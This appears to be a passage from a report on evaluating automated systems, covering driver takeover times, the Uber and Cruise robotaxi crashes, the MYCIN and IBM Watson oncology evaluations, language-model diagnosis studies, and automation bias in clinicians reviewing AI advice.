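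The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little to keep them from growing complacent about the automation. The NTSB found that long distraction like hers is a typical effect of such complacency. Uber relied on her to watch a system that rarely needed her, but it had removed a backup for when she wasn't watching by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

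### How long a takeover takes

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does another task while the software drives. An alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover took 2.72 seconds.

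A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in the 2.72 seconds that pass, on average, before the driver does anything to change its course. When people were holding a device such as a phone, the average rose to 3.61 seconds, or about 100 metres.

These figures don't show how much individual drivers differ. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between the averages of different experiments. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, though the longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, where nobody had to hurry. In another study, which Wang and Zhou cite, individual takeovers in non-critical situations took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at motorway speed would travel more than 700 metres during the slowest of them. Martens and Zhang (2020), who worked on the 129-study analysis, rightly warned in a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*,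 that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A time limit based on the average driver therefore doesn't protect the slow driver who crashes.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and real cars may give different results. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits every situation. It cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

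Drivers also need time after they take control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested how much. In a simulator, 57 people travelled at 100 km/h, and an alarm sounded seven seconds before the car would reach a crash blocking the lane. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. Safety and comfort were best when five or six seconds remained after the driver took control. Adding that to the average takeover time gives roughly eight or nine seconds, more than the seven that many experiments allow and a little less than the ten that Mercedes-Benz gives its customers. Drivers may take a much longer warning for a false alarm.

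Recordings from real roads show that the danger doesn't end as soon as the driver takes over, which is why the extra seconds matter. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the software disengaged. They measured time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Some of this is expected because they chose cases where the gap was already shrinking. The drivers had also fitted their cars with a particular recording system, so they may not be typical.

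A quick takeover is also not always a good one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. It also linked urgent requests to slower takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster in urgent situations. Until somebody resolves that disagreement, designers shouldn't count on urgency to make drivers quicker.

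The alert in Tempe was useless by any of these measures. It gave the operator 0.2 seconds to respond, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data.

### When stopping is not the end of the harm

A car with no driver has to rely on its safe state. The best-known failure of a safe state happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

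The car then moved off again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. At 1.83 seconds, a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off towards the kerb with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. It stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

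In this case the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused further harm. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car left in a lane can block traffic, and Cruise's taxis had already angered the city by obstructing emergency crews. But whether pulling over is safe depends on what has just happened, and the software got that wrong. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent data to indicate that it might have hit a person, and that it should at least have waited for a remote worker's approval before moving.

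Koopman compiled this timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by an engineering consultancy and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers' report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, covers the company's dealings with officials and expressly leaves the safety of the cars to others. The safety lessons are therefore Koopman's own, though the timings come from the company's investigation.

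### Remote assistance

Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could help. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

Robotaxi companies still employ remote workers, but their role is limited. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that remote workers give the cars guidance and do not drive them. The Straits Times reported that a car asks for help when it meets something it can't resolve, such as an unusual obstacle, and the worker supplies context. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. This distinction is easy to miss. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, first described cars as switching control to remote drivers, and then had to correct the article.

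Waymo has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. Half of the assistants are contractors in the Philippines, and a team in the United States deals with accidents and the police. Even if all 70 worked at once, each would have about 43 cars. That can work when a stationary car needs advice about a blocked street, but assistants can't be relied on to stop a car in an emergency. The car has to detect that it needs help before anyone looks, and neither the Uber car nor the Cruise taxi did so in time.

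Tesla keeps its remote operators in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of its robotaxis still have a person on board or a second car following. Someone on board or in the second car is close enough to see the road, but this requires roughly one worker per robotaxi.

### Counting crashes per mile

The strongest evidence for driverless taxis comes from crash counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main comparisons, by Kusano and colleagues. In 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes involving any reported injury, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, than human benchmarks would predict. A follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

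Insurance claims show a similar gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

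Waymo was involved in all of these studies. It employed Kusano and most of his co-authors, and it produced the insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The insurance figures are somewhat harder to dismiss for that reason, because other people file the claims and have a strong incentive to do so. The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. They don't apply to other companies' cars, or to cities and weather in which Waymo hasn't yet operated.

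Deaths are much harder to count because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles but only 1.1 to 1.4 fatal ones per 100 million, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At a rate of 1.34 per 100 million, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 7% chance of having none (e<sup>−2.7</sup>, if the crashes occur independently). City streets also differ from the national average, so even no fatal crashes at that mileage would leave some doubt.

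A rate can also mislead in simpler ways. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which looks a little better than the human figure of 2.1. But the incidents came from many places and included near misses and software faults, while the miles came only from California. The paper urges caution about the comparison. A rate can also understate the danger, because a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to its record but no crash.

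## Testing an expert adviser before relying on it: IBM Watson in cancer care

Bad medical advice is much harder to spot than a self-driving car crash, because one cancer patient can get worse on the best available drug while another recovers after a poor choice. A hospital that buys an expert adviser therefore has to test the advice before doctors rely on it, and the right tests depend on how the software arrives at a recommendation. MYCIN, from the 1970s, applied rules that specialists had supplied. IBM's Watson searched a large library for possible answers and weighed the evidence for each one.

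### MYCIN's rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. It had about 500 if-then rules. Van Melle (1978) gives a typical one in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*: if the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

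MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could identify one, checked which facts those rules required, and searched for other rules that could supply the missing facts. It prompted the doctor for a fact only when the rules couldn't supply it. The doctor could type "why" instead of answering, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Anyone who doubted a conclusion could trace it in the same way to the rules and answers behind it.

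The 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis of *Pseudomonas* infection at 0.6 because the patient's immune system is weak, and another supports it at 0.4 because the patient has serious burns. The first rule leaves 0.4 of the scale unfilled. The second fills four-tenths of that, or 0.16, so the combined factor is 0.76. The order of the rules makes no difference, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1.

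Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that a certainty factor describes a change in belief, so 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance of infection. The chance also depends on how common the infection was to begin with. He showed that the formula agrees exactly with probability theory if each supporting factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.6 then means a ratio of 2.5, and 0.4 means about 1.67. Multiplying them gives 4.17, which converts back to a factor of 0.76. If one in ten such patients has *Pseudomonas*, this evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4.17 to 9, or a probability of about 32%.

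The formula also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. The reports should count for less once someone learns that they all came from one source, but the formula gives the same total either way. A medical program can make this mistake when several rules respond to different signs of one underlying problem. Five rules at 0.4 each would bring the total to 0.92.

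MYCIN's developers knew about much of this. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their account of the scheme, acknowledges how quickly the totals approach 1 and explains that the number attached to a rule often combined how likely an organism was with how much it mattered. *Pseudomonas* got extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. This was medically reasonable, but it meant nobody could check the numbers simply by counting infections. The developers kept the scheme because they thought the program's decisions were good, and the way to check that was to test the decisions themselves.

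### The blinded test of 1979

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test that is still a good model. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN received a written summary of each case and recommended drugs. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

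Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 between them |
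| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member. With only ten cases, the result supports little more than the claim that its prescriptions were about as good as a specialist's. A program that missed the organism in one case out of five would still have had an 11% chance of a perfect score in the last column.

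The raters disagreed so much that even the highest score was only 65%. In one case, most agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rated it unacceptable. A score based on a single specialist's judgment would have depended heavily on which specialist the researchers asked.

Yu and colleagues also strengthened their test by judging prescriptions both for missed organisms and for unnecessary drugs. The doctors who treated the patients never missed an organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that counted only missed organisms would have rewarded this overtreatment.

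Nobody treated a patient on MYCIN's advice in this test. Yu and colleagues left its effect on patient care, its cost and whether doctors would accept it for later studies. MYCIN never entered routine use.

### How Watson answered quiz questions

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show on which a wrong answer costs money. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled watching it beat two human champions in January 2011, a month before the broadcast. The method, which Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) set out in *Building Watson*, had five main steps:

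1. Analyse the question, including what type of thing the answer must be, such as a country or a chess move.
2. Search the stored texts and databases for several hundred candidate answers.
3. Run quick checks that cut these to about 100.
4. Search again for evidence about each remaining candidate, and score that evidence with more than 50 separate programs. Some compared dates or places, while others compared the grammar of the question with the grammar of a passage.
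5. Merge different names for the same answer, rank the candidates, and estimate the chance that the top one is right.

One question was which country shares Chile's longest land border. A simple search pointed to Bolivia, because newspapers had written a lot about a border dispute between the two countries. Watson used geographical evidence and more reliable sources, which supported Argentina, the correct answer. Discounting a popular answer in this way would be useful in medicine, where the treatment with the most articles about it isn't necessarily the best one for the patient.

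Watson gave an answer only when its confidence was high enough. By 2010, it could answer the 70% of questions it was most confident about and get about 85% of them right. IBM could measure this because every quiz question had a known answer. Engineers also used known answers for the last step, training the ranking program on old questions so that it learned which kinds of evidence deserved the most weight.

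Ferrucci and colleagues also tried the system on questions from a government-sponsored research competition. In 2008 its accuracy was above 50% on quiz questions but only about 35% on the competition questions. Accuracy on the competition questions rose above 60% after the team added components made for the competition and retrained the ranking on its questions. The design could therefore work in a new field, but it needed questions from that field with reliable answers. Nobody has a large set of such questions for cancer treatment, where doctors may not know even years later whether another drug would have worked better.

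### From quiz answers to cancer treatment

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York supplied the answers for Watson for Oncology. According to HealthExec, they and IBM's researchers trained the software on hypothetical patients. Internal IBM documents later criticised the training for using only a few such cases and relying on the preferences of a few specialists, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

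Both choices had advantages. Invented cases protect patients' privacy and can cover rare combinations of illness that a hospital might wait years to see, and a small hospital might welcome the judgement of a famous one. But real records include missing test results, old treatments and other diseases, and an adviser trained on tidy cases may handle them badly. The training also changed the meaning of a high ranking from "this answer is probably correct" in the quiz to something closer to "specialists at this New York hospital would probably choose this" in the cancer clinic.

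The oncologist saw a list of treatments marked green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended), each with links to supporting literature.

In 2016 the Defense Science Board repeated the figures of 12 million pages and 30 seconds, which measure only the size of Watson's library and its speed. But the Board finished gathering its information in August 2015, before the troubles at MD Anderson and inside IBM became public.

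### MD Anderson and the internal documents

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a different Watson product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, announced in October 2013. The software was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital shelved it in late 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that an audit by the University of Texas, which runs MD Anderson, put the cost at $62.1 million and found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules.

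The audit was a "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", according to its title, which Becker's Hospital Review gives in full, and it examined how the hospital spent the money. It doesn't show that Watson gave bad advice, though people often cite it as proof of that. It does show how much a hospital can spend on an adviser without coming to rely on it. IBM replied that the research had been a success and that MD Anderson could probably have put the system into use.

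In July 2018, the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, based on slides it had obtained from a 2017 presentation by the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division. The slides showed that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", as KFF Health News noted in *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. In one case, a man was already bleeding severely and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. According to The Daily Beast, a doctor at a Florida hospital complained to IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision.

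IBM said the documents gave an outdated picture of the product. It considered the program a success, and Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reported that the software had by then helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation for the bleeding man came from a system test and didn't concern a real patient. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, also noted that no patients had been harmed.

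These replies deserve some weight. Companies run internal tests to find errors, and a supplier whose tests never find any probably isn't looking hard enough. The more serious charge is that IBM kept promoting the product to hospitals while its own staff were recording such errors. The absence of known harm is only mildly reassuring. Oncologists may well have rejected the dangerous recommendations, as they were meant to, but a subtler mistake could shorten a life without anyone tracing it to the software. The figure of 84,000 patients measures how widely hospitals used Watson, not whether those patients did better.

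In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. The sale was a commercial decision and is not medical evidence about Watson.

### Agreement with doctors

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, how often its advice matched local doctors' choices. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared it with a panel of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. In 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, the panel's choice was among Watson's green or amber treatments.

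The result depends partly on the method. The panel made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave its advice in 2016. To allow for treatments that had become available in the meantime, the panel reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without being told Watson's answer. That was a fair correction, but the panel didn't review the cases where they had agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements tends to raise the score, because it can turn disagreement into agreement but never the reverse.

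Results elsewhere varied widely. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found agreement in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases. They attributed the differences mainly to how common each disease is in China and which drugs doctors use there. In South Korea, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) reported that the treatment for colon cancer matched a green recommendation in about 49% of cases. Counting amber recommendations as well raised the figure to about 66% for the same patients and the same advice.

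A low score can therefore mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that both treatments were reasonable. A high score is ambiguous too. The table below compares two imaginary advisers on the same 100 patients. The local panel chose a sound treatment for 95 of them and overlooked a better one for the other five.

| What the adviser recommended | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
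| The panel's treatment, which was sound | 88 | 80 |
| The panel's treatment, when a better one existed | 5 | 0 |
| A different treatment, equally good | 4 | 15 |
| A different treatment, better than the panel's | 0 | 5 |
| A different treatment, dangerous for this patient | 3 | 0 |
| **Concordance** | **93%** | **80%** |

A hospital that chose by concordance would buy Adviser A, which endangers three patients and repeats the panel's mistake for five others. Adviser B never gives harmful advice and corrects all five mistakes, but each correction lowers its concordance score. To tell the two apart, someone has to review each disagreement and judge whether the adviser or the panel was right. Checking some of the agreements also helps, since an adviser and a panel can follow the same outdated practice.

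High concordance also limits how much good an adviser can do. If it agrees with the panel on 93 of every 100 patients, it can change the treatment of at most seven. It might be more useful at a hospital with no specialist panel, but a study at a hospital that has one doesn't measure that.

Even correct advice may not help anyone. The doctor may already have planned to choose the same drug, or may reject good advice and accept bad advice. The patient may be unable to afford the treatment or too ill to finish it. Cancer doctors care about survival, side effects and quality of life, and the studies from India, China and Korea measured none of these.

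### Language models in diagnosis

Doctors can now get advice from large language models, which don't have MYCIN's readable rules or Watson's separate evidence scores. Recent studies of the models' diagnoses often report impressive results, but the studies test quite different things.

Many tests of medical AI use published case reports. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested a Google model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking for ten possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis 59% of the time, compared with 34% for doctors working without help. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) used 304 cases from the same journal but revealed the facts only when someone asked a question or ordered a test. Microsoft's system diagnosed at least 80% of cases correctly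 and the doctors about 20%, though the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague.

These reports describe real patients, but editors chose them because they were puzzling, and a doctor who already knew the answer had decided which facts to include. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary work in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first released in 2024 and expanded in 2025. Part of the study used unedited records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, when doctors had the least information, OpenAI's o1 model identified the diagnosis or came very close in about 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. The patients' care didn't depend on the model's answers, so the study measured the model's accuracy but not its effect on patients' health.

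A model can also become much less accurate when people use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations. When researchers put the full situation to the models directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The participants were members of the public, so the drop may well be smaller for doctors, who know which symptoms to mention. But a hospital can't assume that a model will be as accurate in use as it was in testing.

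One study did follow patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians used an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes, while others worked without it. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. But when the clinics asked patients afterwards how they were, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

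That doesn't prove the model was useless to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever happens, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect. OpenAI staff were among the authors, which is a reason to repeat the study independently. Still, the study went beyond the Watson concordance studies by measuring what clinicians did with the advice and how their patients fared.

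### The order of tests

An adviser should go through the cheap and safe tests first, so that there are several chances to find its failures before it is used in patient care.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known dangers | Enter cases that each contain a clear reason not to give a certain drug | It recommends the drug even once |
| 2. Past patients | Run it on consecutive real patients from the hospital's own records, none of them used in training | Its accuracy is well below the supplier's figure, or collapses for one disease or group of patients |
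| 3. Blinded review | Mix its advice with doctors' advice and have outside specialists rate both | The specialists reject its advice more often than the doctors', or call any of it dangerous |
| 4. Silent running | Run it on current patients but hide the results from the doctors treating them | It stumbles on missing data, answers too late or omits new treatments |
| 5. Use by doctors | Compare the decisions of doctors who have it with those of doctors who don't | Final decisions are no better, or get worse where its advice is wrong |
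| 6. Patient outcomes | Assign patients or clinics at random to have it or not, then follow survival, complications and quality of life | Patients do no better, or some group does worse |

Invented cases suit the first test, because a tester can make up a patient with severe bleeding and see what the adviser recommends. The trouble with Watson was relying on such cases for training. The second test needs far more patients than MYCIN's ten. If an adviser gives dangerous advice to one patient in 100, a test on ten patients will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a test needs about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

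The fifth test has to include some wrong advice, to check whether doctors catch the errors, and so act as a safeguard, or simply follow the system's advice.

Suppliers object, with some reason, that the last test is too slow. A cancer trial can take five years, by which time the software will have changed and patients will have gone without a useful tool. A hospital can shorten the wait by measuring outcomes that appear sooner, such as serious side effects and emergency admissions, and by introducing the adviser in a few randomly chosen clinics before the rest. It can also accept less evidence for an adviser that only suggests extra articles to read. If it stopped at the third or fourth test for an adviser that recommends chemotherapy, it would know only that the advice looks good to specialists, which is roughly what Yu and colleagues knew about MYCIN in 1979.

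After an update, a system may no longer pass tests it passed before, at any stage. When IBM said that the leaked documents described an old version of Watson, it implied that their criticisms no longer applied. By the same reasoning, a concordance score from an old version no longer applied either. A hospital should record which version it tested and repeat at least the first two tests before switching to a new one.

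## Getting a useful human check on machine diagnoses

A doctor checking a machine's diagnosis often has minutes or even days to do it, while a person supervising a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to act. But the person in the car can see what it is doing on the road, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one. The doctor's review will therefore catch an error only if the doctor has some independent way of noticing it and uses it.

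*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it fails to flag, when other evidence should prevail. A doctor might give a drug because the software wrongly recommended it, or miss a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

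| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image, yet even the most experienced got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. A clinic would also soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 out of 40 mammograms. But radiologists might trust a better product more, so they wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of its errors.

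*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to show that false marks don't mislead experts, especially since wrong suggestions misled the experts in Dratsch's study.

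Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't fully protect doctors from its bad advice either. A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors with this training. They worked through six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's advice. One group got sound advice on every case, while the researchers planted errors in the other group's advice on three. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that the first group scored 84.9% and the second 14 percentage points lower, and that the gap was 18.3 points for first-choice diagnoses.

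Both groups in the trial had AI, so the trial measured how much a model's errors lower the scores of doctors who can consult it. Patel treats the drop as the effect of using AI at all, but doctors with no model might have scored lower than either group.

Planted errors are also more frequent than the errors a good product makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about 2%. In 12 of those 120 readings, the pathologist adopted the model's error and became less accurate. Across the whole trial, pathologists' accuracy improved with the model's help more often than it declined. An accurate model can therefore do more good than harm even though its users miss some of its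 mistakes.

### Whether the reviewer improves the result

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only ordinary reference sources had 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

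Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a reviewer corrects four of its ten errors but overturns five of its correct answers. That leaves 89 correct diagnoses. Counting only the errors the reviewer caught would make the review look useful, although it made the result slightly worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that such losses are common. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but real 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

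That is a hard standard to meet, because a hospital rarely knows in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on a given task. Combinations did beat people working alone, and the experiments cover many fields besides medicine and older models than those now on sale. Still, the result undermines the assumption that adding a reviewer can only make a system safer. It suggests that hospitals should ask which cases the reviewer judges better than the machine, and whether the reviewer can recognize them.

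### Why reviewers miss errors

The result of the mammogram experiment was probably due to *anchoring*, in which people start from a number or answer they are given and adjust it too little. A radiologist who reads "probably benign" before looking at the image may search it for reasons to agree. Fluent text from a language model could strengthen the effect by sounding more certain than it should, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

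#### Too many alarms

Staff who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. The best-known example of software likely to cause it is a sepsis alarm sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

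The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Just 7% of all sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by doctors. Wong and colleagues did not measure how staff reacted to the alerts, so alert fatigue is a reasonable inference from the alert counts.

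Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), then explained part of the original version's trouble. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was 87% with scores from the whole stay, 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, in which case it couldn't serve as a second opinion.

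#### Lost practice

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the job without the machine, and that ability may fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

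Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. The study didn't assign patients at random, so the drop might reflect differences between the two groups that the researchers couldn't see. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off. Lost skill or reduced attention would be a problem for a hospital that relies on those doctors to notice what the software misses.

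#### Too little time or information

The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath lists busy clinics, tiredness and pay that rewards speed as likely to make automation bias worse, but the trial did not test whether they do.

A lack of information is easier to demonstrate. A doctor who reviews a drug recommendation using only the facts that the software collected can check the reasoning but not the facts. If the patient forgot to mention a bleeding ulcer, a recommendation to continue a blood thinner will look sensible, and more time wouldn't help the doctor catch the error.

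### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore seems to weaken anchoring without helping people tell good advice from bad.

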